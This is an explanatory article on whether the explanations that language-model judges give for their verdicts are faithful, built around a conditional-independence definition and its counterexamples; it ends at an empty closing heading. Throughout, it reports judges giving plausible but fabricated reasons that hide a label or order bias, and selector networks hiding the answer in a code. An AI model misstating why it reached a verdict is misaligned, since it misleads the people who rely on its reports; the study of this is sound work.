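# Faithful explanations from language-model judges: the conditional-invariance definition and the difficulty of checking it

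## Judges that give reasons, and what it means for a reason to be faithful

A language-model judge is a language model that compares or scores texts, usually ones that other language models wrote. It returns a verdict, such as a score or a choice between two candidates, and usually a few sentences of explanation. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the judge works from criteria or a rubric with entries like correctness, relevance and coherence. The judge's explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the verdict. Researchers disagree about how to establish that, and to some extent about what "faithful" should mean.

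### One comparison, start to finish

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) uses a simple judge as its baseline. The prompt describes the model as a careful judge and includes a document, two summaries of it, and a label beside each summary. The label identifies the kind of system that wrote the summary, either a large language model or an older "extractive" program that picks sentences out of the source. The model decides which summary is better overall, giving first its verdict (Summary 1 ahead, Summary 2 ahead, or a tie) and then an explanation of two to four sentences. A typical reply might put Summary 1 ahead and explain that Summary 1 covers the main findings and reads smoothly, while Summary 2 leaves out the conclusion.

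Coverage, accuracy and fluency are evidential features here, meaning properties of the texts that the verdict should be based on. The label is a non-evidential cue, because changing it makes a summary no better or worse.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of language-model judges. It described judges that compare two answers, grade a single answer, or grade an answer against a reference solution. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The paper credits language-model judges with two advantages, scale and explainability, the latter because they give explanations along with their scores. But explainability is an advantage only to the extent that the explanations are faithful, and high agreement on verdicts is not evidence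 that they are.

Researchers turned to automatic graders as the volume of evaluations grew, because human grading is slow and expensive, according to *LLM judges on trial* by the UK government's AI Security Institute. By 2026 judges are used for much more than benchmarks. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, lists comparing models, selecting synthetic training data, and providing reward signals for reinforcement learning, which is training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Developers also use judges in safety testing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, calls the model the company's most aligned to date on an automated behavioural audit. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a second-hand summary of how Anthropic ran that audit on an earlier model, one model probes the target in 2,300 simulated sessions and a separate judge model scores the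 target's behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combined interviews with a survey of practitioners, found that 74% of deployed agents relied mainly on human evaluation. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) found a similar reliance among product teams who wanted to automate. One participant thought automated evaluation worked best when it gave examples of where an output was strong or weak, and cared less about numerical scores. For a developer like this, the reason matters more than the verdict, and a wrong reason leads them to fix the wrong thing.

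### Reasons written after the verdict

Whoever writes the prompt decides where the explanation goes, or whether there is one. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reprints a pairwise prompt that forbids any explanation, and others that ask for the explanation first and the verdict afterwards. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, writes the two orders as conditional probabilities. With r for the verdict and e for the explanation, and with the upright bar read as "given", they are:

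- predict-then-explain: the model draws r from Pr(r | input), then e from Pr(e | input, r);
- explain-then-predict: the model draws e from Pr(e | input), then r from Pr(r | input, e).

A language model writes from left to right, and each word depends only on the text before it. When the verdict comes first, the explanation plays no part in it and is called post-hoc. The model is then continuing a text that contains two summaries and a stated preference, and a likely continuation is what a person would write to defend that preference. Two summaries of one document differ in many ways, and some of those differences will favour whichever summary the model picked, so there is nearly always material for a decent defence. If the label tipped the verdict toward Summary 1, the explanation can still praise that summary's coverage accurately and in good prose, because nothing in the procedure compares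 the explanation with the computation that produced the verdict.

A post-hoc explanation can still be right. The same network reads the same summaries when it gives the verdict and when it explains it, and the explanation may well name the feature that moved the verdict. But a reader sees the same kind of text whether or not it does.

An explanation written before the verdict can influence it, but may still leave out something that mattered. Zheng and colleagues' pairwise prompts ask for the explanation first. In one case, they gave GPT-4 two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan. When answer A came first, GPT-4 chose A as the more detailed and cited its points on dress code and language. When answer B came first, it chose B as the more detailed and cited its advice on titles and eye contact. Each answer contains the points cited, but only the order had changed, and neither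 explanation mentions order. This pair alone is weak evidence that order affected the verdict, since a model's verdict can also vary when the prompt stays the same. But over a set of pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts after a swap in only 65.0% of cases, and in 30.0% it favoured whichever answer came first.

### Faithful, plausible, useful, accurate

The etiquette explanations are plausible but, at least about the order, not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction in the form Sun still uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. Their example of plausibility without any assurance of faithfulness is a system in which a separate component learns to write explanations from examples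 written by people. Training makes that component's explanations sound right without tying them to the model whose decision they explain. In a language-model judge, one network writes both the verdict and the explanation, which ties the two more closely but still doesn't guarantee that the explanation is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about readers who mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. They imagine a court that receives a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the human judge believes is the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst case, because legal consequences follow from a false belief about why the model made its prediction. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, find the same tension between plausibility and faithfulness in older, simpler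 models and argue that the scale and architecture of language models make it worse.

An explanation's usefulness is also separate from its faithfulness. Sun calls this utility, meaning whether the explanation helps people do what they set out to do. In a thought experiment from Jacovi and Goldberg, a system explains its answers by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show which words influenced the model.

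On their view, asking people whether an explanation is good therefore measures only its plausibility. Anyone who needs the explanation doesn't already understand the model's reasoning, so they have nothing to compare the explanation with. This seems right about someone who reads a single explanation in isolation. It is too strong if it also covers someone who can rerun the judge, since swapping the two etiquette answers was enough to expose a cause that both explanations left out.

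Model raters have a similar difficulty. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines explanations that language models gave for denying requests. Three language models, which had written some of the explanations themselves, rated them from 1 to 5. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the raters gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or a 5. These ratings barely tracked the paper's measure of fidelity, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of good explanations from bad. Asking instead whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved helped a good deal with a different property, on which one rater reached 0.97.

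Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is much shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information and will differ from what the model did on some inputs. Anyone who treats faithfulness as a yes-or-no property can refute any method of explanation by finding such an input, a strategy Jacovi and Goldberg found in much of the literature they reviewed. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is, either for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs. Their argument establishes that mismatches must exist but not how common or serious they are, which is the practical question for a language-model judge. An explanation that omits a minor point of style is a tolerable approximation, but one that attributes the verdict to coverage when the label decided it misleads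 the reader about the main reason for the verdict.

"Faithful" can also describe summaries, which causes confusion because judges often grade them. A summary is faithful to its source if it states only what the source supports. Tapwal and colleagues use both senses. Their prompt for producing summaries asks for a "faithful" one, and they study whether the judge's explanations are faithful to its decisions. A judge may correctly say that Summary 2 invents a date when it actually ranked Summary 2 lower because of its label. Its explanation is then accurate about the summary but unfaithful to the verdict. From here on, "faithful" describes how an explanation relates to its verdict.

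### Probability, independence and intervention

Arguments about faithfulness often use a few ideas from probability and causal inference. The invented numbers below introduce them. Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs of summaries, and someone records whether Summary 1 covers more or less of the document than the other summary, which label it carried, and how often the judge chose it.

| Coverage of Summary 1 | Label on Summary 1 | Comparisons | Judge chose Summary 1 | Share |
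|---|---|---|---|---|
| fuller | language model | 80 | 64 | 0.80 |
| fuller | extractive | 20 | 16 | 0.80 |
| thinner | language model | 20 | 6 | 0.30 |
| thinner | extractive | 80 | 24 | 0.30 |

The judge chose Summary 1 in 110 of the 200 comparisons, so the plain probability of that verdict is 0.55. A conditional probability counts only the cases that meet some condition. Among the 100 comparisons where Summary 1 carried the language-model label, the judge chose it 70 times, so Pr(Summary 1 | language-model label) = 0.70. With the extractive label, the probability is 0.40. Someone who looked only at labels and verdicts would conclude that the judge favours language models.

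The rows of the table suggest otherwise. Where Summary 1 is fuller, the judge chose it 80% of the time under either label, and where it is thinner, 30% of the time under either label. Once coverage is on the table, the label adds nothing to a prediction of the verdict. Statisticians say that the verdict is conditionally independent of the label given coverage, and write it

Pr(verdict | coverage, label) = Pr(verdict | coverage).

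The gap between 0.70 and 0.40 arose because the language model wrote most of the fuller summaries, so its label tended to appear on summaries with good coverage. Without the coverage column, no one could have found this explanation from the two numbers alone.

An experimenter can do without the missing column by setting the label instead of observing it. Suppose the experimenter takes the same 200 pairs, leaves every text unchanged, and puts the language-model label on Summary 1 throughout. If nothing else about the texts varies with the label, this judge will choose Summary 1 in 80 of the 100 fuller cases and 30 of the 100 thinner ones, which is again 110 of 200, or 0.55. Putting the extractive label on Summary 1 throughout also gives 0.55. Causal notation uses "do" to mark a value that is set rather than observed, and Tapwal and colleagues use this notation for their own experiments. Here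 Pr(Summary 1 | label = language model) is 0.70, while Pr(Summary 1 | do(label = language model)) is 0.55.

Suppose another judge chooses Summary 1 in 130 of the 200 pairs (0.65) under the language-model label and in 90 (0.45) under the extractive one. The texts were identical in both runs, so neither coverage nor any other property of the texts, measured or not, can explain the difference of 0.20. Unless the difference is random variation between runs, the label caused it.

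### Five accounts of a faithful reason

Nobody can watch a model's reasoning directly and compare the explanation with it. As Sun puts the problem, researchers therefore rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. For language-model judges there are five main candidates:

- Conditional invariance, which Tapwal and colleagues describe as a standard formalization, requires that someone who already knows the evidential features would not change the probability of any verdict after learning the explanation.
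- Cue invariance, which they offer as a testable substitute, requires that verdicts and measurable properties of explanations stay the same when an experimenter changes the cues and leaves the texts alone.
- Disclosure requires that an explanation mention any cue that swayed the verdict.
- Agreement with measured influence requires that the features an explanation names be the ones that move the verdict when an experimenter alters or removes them.
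- Correspondence with internal computation requires that the explanation match what researchers find in the model's own activations and circuits as it reaches the verdict.

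## Faithfulness as conditional invariance

Tapwal and colleagues first define faithfulness in words. An explanation is faithful if it reflects exactly the evidential features of the fixed texts that determine the judge's ranking. The word "exactly" rules out two kinds of error. An explanation can include a feature that didn't affect the ranking, such as fluency when only coverage mattered, or omit one that did, such as fluency when both mattered. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a survey of formal properties of explanations, gives similar definitions for methods that score the importance of each input feature. The strictest of these covers both false positives and false negatives, which is close to what "exactly" requires.

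Tapwal and colleagues then restate the definition as a condition on probabilities, their equation 1:

Pr(r | X, e) = Pr(r | X).

As before, r is the verdict (here a ranking of the summaries) and e is the explanation. X stands for the evidential features. The paper adds subscripts to show that all three belong to one judge and one document.

The equality must hold for every possible verdict and explanation. A faithful explanation contains only evidence, so a reader who already has all the evidence can't use it to predict the verdict any better. If the explanation does improve the prediction, it must contain information from somewhere else, and Tapwal and colleagues want to exclude explanations influenced by something other than evidence.

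### Equivalent forms

Equation 1 is a statement of conditional independence, often written r ⊥ e | X. It has three other common forms:

- Pr(r, e | X) = Pr(r | X) × Pr(e | X). Given the evidence, the probability of a verdict and an explanation occurring together is the product of their separate probabilities.
- Pr(e | X, r) = Pr(e | X). Given the evidence, learning the verdict doesn't help anyone predict the explanation, which is an awkward requirement for explanations that name the winner.
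- I(r; e | X) = 0. The conditional mutual information between verdict and explanation is zero.

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy and a certain outcome has none. The mutual information I(r; e | X) = H(r | X) − H(r | X, e) is the average amount by which reading the explanation reduces uncertainty about the verdict. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when equation 1 holds. Because it measures the size of a violation, it suits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

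These forms describe which verdicts and explanations occur together and contain no do-operator, whereas the definition in words is about what determined the verdict. Connecting the forms to the definition requires a causal argument. If verdict and explanation remain associated once the texts are known, then either one influences the other or something outside the texts influences both. Tapwal and colleagues are mainly concerned with an outside influence, such as a label.

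### A label that changes the verdict and the wording

Suppose a judge with some randomness in its output compares the same two summaries, A and B, 200 times. In half the runs it sees a label that credits A to a language model, and in the other half it sees none. The label raises the probability of choosing A from 0.5 to 0.9. It also raises the share of explanations that call A "polished" from 20% to 80%, and nothing else affects the use of that word. With these invented numbers, the runs divide as follows.

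| Label on A | Explanation calls A "polished" | Runs | Judge chose A | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | yes | 80 | 72 | 0.90 |
| shown | no | 20 | 18 | 0.90 |
| absent | yes | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| absent | no | 80 | 40 | 0.50 |

Someone who knows the texts but can't see the label would put the probability of A at 140 out of 200, or 0.70. If the explanation contains the word "polished", the probability rises to 82 out of 100, or 0.82. Without the word, it falls to 0.58. Equation 1 doesn't hold, because it requires the probability to be 0.70 in both cases.

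The texts never changed, so A was equally polished in every run. Here the word "polished" helps predict the verdict only because it helps a reader guess whether the label was there, even though it sounds like a comment on the writing. Once the reader knows whether the label was there, the word doesn't improve the prediction, because the share is 0.90 in both labelled rows and 0.50 in both unlabelled ones.

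The mutual information in this example is only about 0.05 bits, out of 0.88 bits of initial uncertainty about the verdict. It is small, even though the label moved the verdict by 40 percentage points, because "polished" is an unreliable sign of the label. If the word appeared in every labelled run and no others, the mutual information would be about 0.15 bits. If the label did not affect the wording, it would be zero, even though the label still affected the verdict. The size of a violation therefore depends on how strongly the cue affects both the explanation and the verdict.

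The best argument for equation 1 is that we can use it without knowing which cue is influencing the judge. With the label column deleted, the table still gives 0.82 against 0.58. Any outside influence that changes the verdict and explanation together can produce a difference like this, if it varies from run to run. By contrast, testing whether explanations disclose a cue requires choosing a particular cue first.

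### Rationalization bias

Tapwal and colleagues write that some explanations are persuasive to people but cite features that didn't cause the decision. In such cases, they write, equation 1 fails and Pr(r | X, e) ≠ Pr(r | X). They call the systematic production of these "plausible-but-unfaithful rationales" rationalization bias.

The word "systematic" matters because a single explanation can't establish a probability. A judge that calls a summary polished may be right, and may have chosen the summary for that reason. In the invented example, the bias is the pattern across 200 runs.

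The inequality is narrower than the verbal description. It doesn't measure whether people find an explanation persuasive, so a garbled explanation that revealed the label would violate equation 1 just as a fluent one would. Tapwal and colleagues also assert, but don't derive, that citing features with no causal role makes the equality fail.

They use the term more loosely in an appendix, for changes in verdicts when both summaries come from the same model but are labeled as coming from different models. Those changes show that labels affect decisions, but the paper defines the bias in terms of explanations. The stricter meaning, systematic failure of equation 1, is the useful one for assessing the formula.

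### Two readings of the evidence

So far X has meant the texts themselves, as it does in the paper's introduction, where X is the source document and the candidate summaries. In the formal definition, X is instead the features of those texts that determine the ranking. In the methodology section, X is a set of observable properties of each summary, such as length, fluency, coverage and factuality, whether or not they affected the verdict. The paper therefore leaves open whether X is the whole text or a list of features, and the choice changes what equation 1 requires.

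If X is the whole text, checking the equality means comparing runs on identical texts. Every property of the texts stays constant, including those nobody has thought of. Only things outside the texts can vary, such as the label, the order of the summaries, and randomness in the judge's output. Tapwal and colleagues remove most of that randomness by running their judges at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word.

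On this reading, a violation requires an outside influence, and their notation shows why. They first write the explanation as e = f(S), where S is the set of summaries. If the texts alone determined the explanation, equation 1 could never fail. For the experiments they write e = f(S, p), where p is the labelling condition, so the explanation can differ while the texts stay the same.

If X is a list of features, the comparison is between different texts with the same scores on the list, and the explanation can carry information about anything the list leaves out. Suppose the list contains only coverage, and A is the more fluent summary in half of the pairs with equal coverage. In those pairs, the judge chooses A 80% of the time when A is more fluent and 40% of the time when B is. The explanation always correctly states which summary is more fluent. An observer who knows only that coverage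 is equal would put the probability that the judge chooses A at 0.60. Reading that A is more fluent would raise that estimate to 0.80.

So equation 1 fails, even though no label was present and the explanation accurately reported a legitimate reason. If X were the whole text, the same explanation would cause no violation, because the texts determine which summary is more fluent. A violation can count as evidence of an outside influence only if the feature list includes everything in the texts that mattered.

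Someone also has to decide which properties belong on the list, because equation 1 doesn't specify them. The paper treats length as evidence by including it among the observable properties, but treats it as a cue in a test that pads a summary with redundant text and counts the judge's attraction to the longer version as a weakness. Either choice can be reasonable, since a longer summary may cover more or may just repeat itself.

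The whole-text reading is the stronger version of the proposal. It clearly separates the texts from everything outside them, and an experimenter can hold the texts fixed. But it fits poorly with the definition in words, which requires exactly the features that determined the verdict. The whole text also includes features that made no difference.

### Where the formula comes from

Tapwal and colleagues call equation 1 a standard formalization but cite no source for it, and none of the 28 works in their reference list is about invariance. Conditional independence is standard in probability theory. Earlier research on explanations uses conditions of the same form, but it gives the explanation a different role or treats the equality as a bad sign.

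One line of work trains a system to select a few words from a text as the "rationale" for a label. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) requires the selected words R to be sufficient, meaning that Pr(Y | R) = Pr(Y | X), where Y is the label and X is the full text. Since R is part of X, this is equivalent to Pr(Y | R, X) = Pr(Y | R), so given the rationale, the rest of the text adds no information about the label. Equation 1 reverses these roles, with the explanation adding no information.

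That paper also shows how a system can satisfy a purely probabilistic condition without explaining anything. A selector could pick the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The word's position would reveal the label perfectly, so the rationale would be sufficient. To exclude such codes, the paper requires the unselected words to predict the label less well than the rationale does.

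Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, add the idea of invariance. They divide the data into environments E, such as reviews of different brands of beer, and require Y ⊥ E | Z, where Y is the output and Z is the rationale. Once the rationale is known, knowing the environment must not help predict the output. In their toy example, three features each predict the output with probability 0.9, but only one of them causes it. They then raise the probability of the causal feature from 0.5 to 0.6. That feature still predicts the output with probability 0.9, but the probabilities for the other two change to about 0.926 and 0.912, which shows that they are not causal.

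For a language-model judge, the analogous condition would be Pr(r | e, C) = Pr(r | e), with the label C as the environment, so that the label would add no information about the verdict once the explanation is known. An explanation that stated the label's influence could meet this condition while violating equation 1. Chang and colleagues want rationales that identify causes of the true outcome, rather than a definition of faithfulness, and they note that a rationale based on a spurious correlation may report the model's behaviour faithfully.

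Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define a condition on predictions only, not explanations. They require that f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), where f is the model's prediction and X(z) is the text as it would have been if some irrelevant attribute had the value z. For instance, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review shouldn't change its predicted sentiment. This is closer to Tapwal and colleagues' cue invariance than to equation 1, although Tapwal's cue is a label beside the text, while Veitch's attribute changes the text itself.

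Veitch and colleagues also distinguish invariance from conditional independence. They prove that an invariant predictor must satisfy certain independence conditions, which depend on whether the text causes the outcome or the outcome causes the text. But a predictor can satisfy the relevant condition without being invariant. This is a reason for caution about equation 1, which Tapwal and colleagues call an invariance, although it is only an independence condition.

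The closest match in form to equation 1 comes from research on models that reason before they answer. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a "common cause" structure in which the written reasoning and the answer are conditionally independent given the instruction. This is equation 1 with the instruction as the evidence. But Bao and colleagues consider this structure a defect, because they want a chain in which the instruction produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

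They found the common-cause pattern when GPT-3.5 Turbo added long numbers. Its accuracy was 0.782 with its own reasoning, 0.768 when they supplied correct steps, and 0.764 when they corrupted the digits in the steps. Suggesting a wrong answer in the instruction cut accuracy to 0.228. But on school-level word problems, correct steps raised accuracy from 0.742 to 1.000 and corrupted steps reduced it to 0.018. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) extends the method to reasoning models by adding the models' separate thinking stage as a fourth variable.

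The disagreement with Tapwal and colleagues is partly about the order of the text. Reasoning that comes before an answer is supposed to influence it, while an explanation that comes after a verdict cannot. But when a judge explains first, equation 1 seems to favour reasoning that does not influence the verdict, which Bao and colleagues treat as a fault.

Measures of explanation quality often reward the gap that equation 1 sets to zero. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) describes a common approach that trains one model to predict a label from the input and another to predict it from the input plus the rationale. The rationale scores higher the more it improves the prediction. Because a rationale can score well by restating the label, as *RORA* (2024) also points out, *REV* measures what it adds beyond a "vacuous" sentence that merely combines the question and answer, such as one stating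 that mushrooms keep fresh in the refrigerator. The aim is to measure new information that supports a label, which is different from measuring faithfulness.

Other papers treat prediction as central to faithfulness. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) uses the phrase "standard notion" for a measure of whether someone can derive the decision from the input and the explanation together. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This makes informativeness a virtue, but it doesn't directly contradict equation 1, which concerns the verdict already given and an observer who has all the evidence. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats the choice among competing criteria as needing justification in each setting. An earlier paper may define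 faithful explanations by equation 1, but the literature has no single standard formula.

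## Where the formula and the verbal definition come apart

Equation 1 should hold for explanations that report what determined the verdict and fail for those that don't, but in some simple cases it does the opposite. Tapwal and colleagues don't discuss these cases, and the judges and numbers in them are hypothetical.

### Two judges and three explanations

Suppose a judge compares summaries A and B with no labels. A is longer and covers more of the document, while B reads better. X is the whole text.

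One judge always chooses the longer summary. It chooses A for that reason, but explains that A covers more of the document. The explanation is a fabrication, since coverage played no part in the choice. Equation 1 still holds, because someone who knows how this judge responds to these texts already gives A a probability of 1, and reading the explanation doesn't change that. The equation would also hold if the explanation praised A's humor, since there is no uncertainty about the verdict for an explanation to reduce. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026), a paper on text representations, mentions the general fact that a variable automatically satisfies conditional independence when the conditioning information already fixes it.

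The judges in Tapwal and colleagues' experiments are much like this one. At temperature 0, with no labels and the summaries in a fixed order, a judge gives one verdict per pair, so any explanation satisfies equation 1.

The other judge is less consistent. In 70% of runs it judges by coverage and chooses A, and in 30% it judges by readability and chooses B. Each time, it correctly explains which property it used, so its explanations satisfy the verbal definition about as well as any could. But the probability of A given the texts alone is 0.7, and adding the explanation changes it to 1 or 0, so equation 1 fails by a wide margin. The explanation removes all 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the verdict, roughly 17 times as much as the word "polished" removed in the earlier example, where a label did distort the judge's choice.

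Suppose the inconsistent judge drops its honest explanations and writes the same sentence every time: "The better summary was chosen after careful comparison." Because the sentence never varies, it carries no information. A's probability is 0.7 both before and after someone reads it, so Equation 1 holds exactly.

| Judge | Explanation | Pr(A), given the texts | Pr(A), given the texts and explanation | Equation 1 | Reports what decided the verdict? |
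|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always chooses the longer summary | credits coverage | 1 | 1 | holds | no |
| goes by coverage or readability at random | names the property it used | 0.7 | 1 or 0 | fails | yes |
| goes by coverage or readability at random | same empty sentence every time | 0.7 | 0.7 | holds | no |

### When the explanation reveals the verdict

These cases follow from a more general result. If a reader who has the texts can always tell from the explanation which verdict it defends, then equation 1 holds exactly when the texts determine the verdict.

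To prove this, take any texts x and any explanation e that the judge might write about them. Because e reveals the verdict, Pr(r | x, e) is 1 for one verdict and 0 for the rest. If equation 1 holds, Pr(r | x) has the same values, so the texts alone make one verdict certain. Conversely, suppose the texts alone make one verdict certain. Learning e can't change that, so Pr(r | x, e) = Pr(r | x) for every such e.

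The same result in bits gives the size of a violation. When the explanation reveals the verdict, no uncertainty is left after reading it, so the mutual information is simply

I(r; e | X) = H(r | X).

The right-hand side doesn't contain e, so the violation is the same size whether the explanation credits coverage, length or something irrelevant. For explanations of this kind, equation 1 constrains how the judge decides but not what reason it gives.

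The result holds even if the explanation doesn't fully reveal the verdict. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, and a reader with the texts and the explanation guesses the right one 95% of the time. The remaining uncertainty about the verdict is then at most 0.29 bits. For a judge that chooses A with probability 0.7, the violation is therefore at least 0.59 bits, no matter how honest the explanation is.

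Most judges' explanations reveal the verdict, since it would be strange to explain why one summary is better without indicating which one. For such a judge, equation 1 amounts to requiring that no label, ordering or random choice ever changes the verdict. This is a reasonable requirement, but an experimenter can test it from the verdicts alone.

The result also affects one of Tapwal and colleagues' measurements, which compares explanations written with and without a misleading label in cases where the verdict stays the same. Equation 1 holds in these cases however much the explanation's wording changes. A rewritten reason may well be a sign of rationalization, but it does not violate equation 1. To count it as a fault, Tapwal and colleagues need the separate condition on explanations that they include in cue invariance.

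### Possible repairs

One repair is to delete the verdict from the explanation before applying the equation, so that "A is better because it covers more" becomes "the chosen summary covers more". This helps with explanations that name the winner but otherwise discuss the two summaries evenly. It doesn't help with the inconsistent judge, because a reader with both texts can see that A covers more and can still infer the verdict. Honest reasons tend to reveal more as they become more specific, so a judge could satisfy the repaired equation by being vague. The deletion also makes no difference for the judge that goes by length, whose fabricated reason satisfies the equation with or without it.

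A defender of equation 1 could also treat sampling noise as part of the conditions, alongside the texts. Let N be the random seed, the number that fixes all of a judge's random choices. The condition becomes

Pr(r | X, N, e) = Pr(r | X, N).

Suppose a judge runs on ten seeds and chooses A on seven. When a label credits A to a language model, the judge chooses A on those seven and two more. Half the runs show the label. A reader who knows the seed, but not whether the label was shown, can predict the verdict on eight seeds and has an even chance on the other two. An explanation that names the winner removes the uncertainty on those two, so the mutual information between the explanation and the verdict, given the seed, is 0.2 bits on average. If the label had no effect, it would be zero.

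Fixing the seed improves the formula. Harmless randomness no longer counts as a violation, the inconsistent judge's honest explanations pass, and a label that changes verdicts is still detected. This version is probably closer to what Tapwal and colleagues intend, since they remove sampling noise from their experiments. But with the seed fixed, every judge is deterministic unless something outside the texts interferes, so fabricated reasons pass just as they did for the judge that goes by length. The repair also allows an explanation to leave out the role of chance, and the verbal definition is unclear about whether it may. If chance decided between coverage and readability, the evidence alone didn't determine the verdict, and a complete explanation would arguably have to mention chance.

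Neither repair depends on whether the stated reason is the right one. A definition that does must include a requirement on the explanation's content. One option is to require that the features an explanation names be the ones that change the verdict when an experimenter alters them. This is a different account of faithfulness, and checking it requires experiments. Another option uses only conditional probability and reverses equation 1.

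### Requiring the explanation to be sufficient

Applied to a judge, the sufficiency condition from research on rationales requires that the texts add nothing to the explanation:

Pr(r | e, X) = Pr(r | e).

Research on feature selection, which looks for the parts of an input that account for a label, widely uses this condition. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) applies it to selected features. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) looks for the smallest set of features that satisfies it. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) relaxes it by looking for a minimal set of features that preserves a model's prediction while keeping the approximation error within a chosen limit. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in bits, I(Y; X_j | C) = 0, which means that once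 a reader knows the concepts C, no remaining feature X_j adds any information about the output Y. Evidence locking, in which a judge scores only from notes it has already written, is an attempt to make the notes sufficient in this sense.

Sufficiency rules out the empty sentence. Suppose the judge that chooses by length compares 100 pairs, and Summary 1 is longer in 50 of them. Someone who reads only "The better summary was chosen after careful comparison" gives Summary 1 a 0.5 probability of being chosen. Seeing the texts changes that probability to 1 or 0, so the sentence isn't sufficient.

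Sufficiency only partly deals with the fabricated reason. Suppose the longer summary also covers more of the document in 80 of the 100 pairs, whether the longer one is Summary 1 or Summary 2. If the explanation says only that Summary 1 covers more, and says so whenever that is true, a reader would give Summary 1 a 0.8 probability of being the winner. Reading the texts would then change that probability, so sufficiency fails, as it should. But if the explanation says "Summary 1 is better because it covers more", the reader already knows the verdict and the texts add nothing. Sufficiency then holds whatever the stated reason is, because the explanation names the winner.

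Requiring the explanation to be as small as possible is reasonable, because a copy of the whole input is always sufficient. In feature selection, however, favoring brevity encourages shortcuts like naming the winner. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues studied jointly trained systems in which one network selects features and another predicts the label from them. One such system classified handwritten digits from a single selected pixel with 96% accuracy. One pixel can't show which digit it belongs to. Like the selector that picked first or last words, the selecting network had worked out the answer itself and encoded it in the pixel's location. They also prove that when the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best strategy for a system under pressure to select few features is to select at most one.

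The usual defence is to keep the predicting network from learning such a code. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues train it on randomly chosen features. Ellinson and colleagues keep the joint training but replace unselected features with random values instead of a fixed value such as zero, which makes the gaps harder to use as a signal. A language-model judge can convey its verdict without a hidden code by naming the winner in its explanation.

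### Explanations that have seen the answer

A model gives a post-hoc explanation after it has stated its verdict. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) examines a similar situation in feature attribution, where a method scores each part of an input by its relation to an output. Several popular methods, including LIME and SHAP, produce different scores for different labels. When such a method explains the true label, the highest-scoring features can predict that label better than the full input does.

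The selected features can predict the outcome better than the full input that contains them, because the selection depends on the outcome and so leaks information about it. In the paper's example, a hospital patient's discharge notes imply a 55% chance of readmission. The notes say that the patient "denies chest pain", and if the method drops the word "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%. Suppose that the selected features imply an 80% chance of readmission for patients who are readmitted, and a 70% chance of staying out for those who aren't. The full notes then give the actual outcome an average probability of 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.51, while the selected features give it 0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.70, or about 0.76.

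Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath tested seven label-dependent methods on heart recordings, retinal images and discharge notes. When given the true label, many of them scored higher with a subset of features than with the full input on all three datasets. An imperfect evaluation model could also produce this pattern, but methods that provably can't leak on average exceeded the full-input score only slightly, which suggests that leakage explains most of the excess.

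Equation 1 is almost a ban on leakage. If we replace the verdict with the true label, it requires that someone who knows the input learn nothing more about the label from the explanation. This is a good rule for a method meant to help people predict an outcome, because the method shouldn't have access to the outcome. But a judge's explanation is about a verdict the judge has already reached, and it would be hard to explain that verdict without knowing it.

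The paper also has a result for explanations of a model's *predicted* label. The input determines the prediction, so a method that uses the prediction can't leak the true label on average, but it can still make the prediction look more certain than it is for particular inputs. In the paper's example, a model gives a patient a 52% chance of dying, and a clinician who reads only the highlighted passages may miss the evidence for survival. A judge that narrowly prefers A can mislead in a similar way by listing only A's merits. If the texts determine the verdict, equation 1 holds for that list, however one-sided it is.

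The proposed remedy is to choose features that keep the label's probabilities close to what the full input implies. For a near-tie between summaries, the explanation would also have to mention the case for B. On average, methods built on this principle scored better than label-dependent methods that used the predicted label on heart recordings and retinal images, but slightly worse on discharge notes.

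### Encoding, and a better version of equation 1

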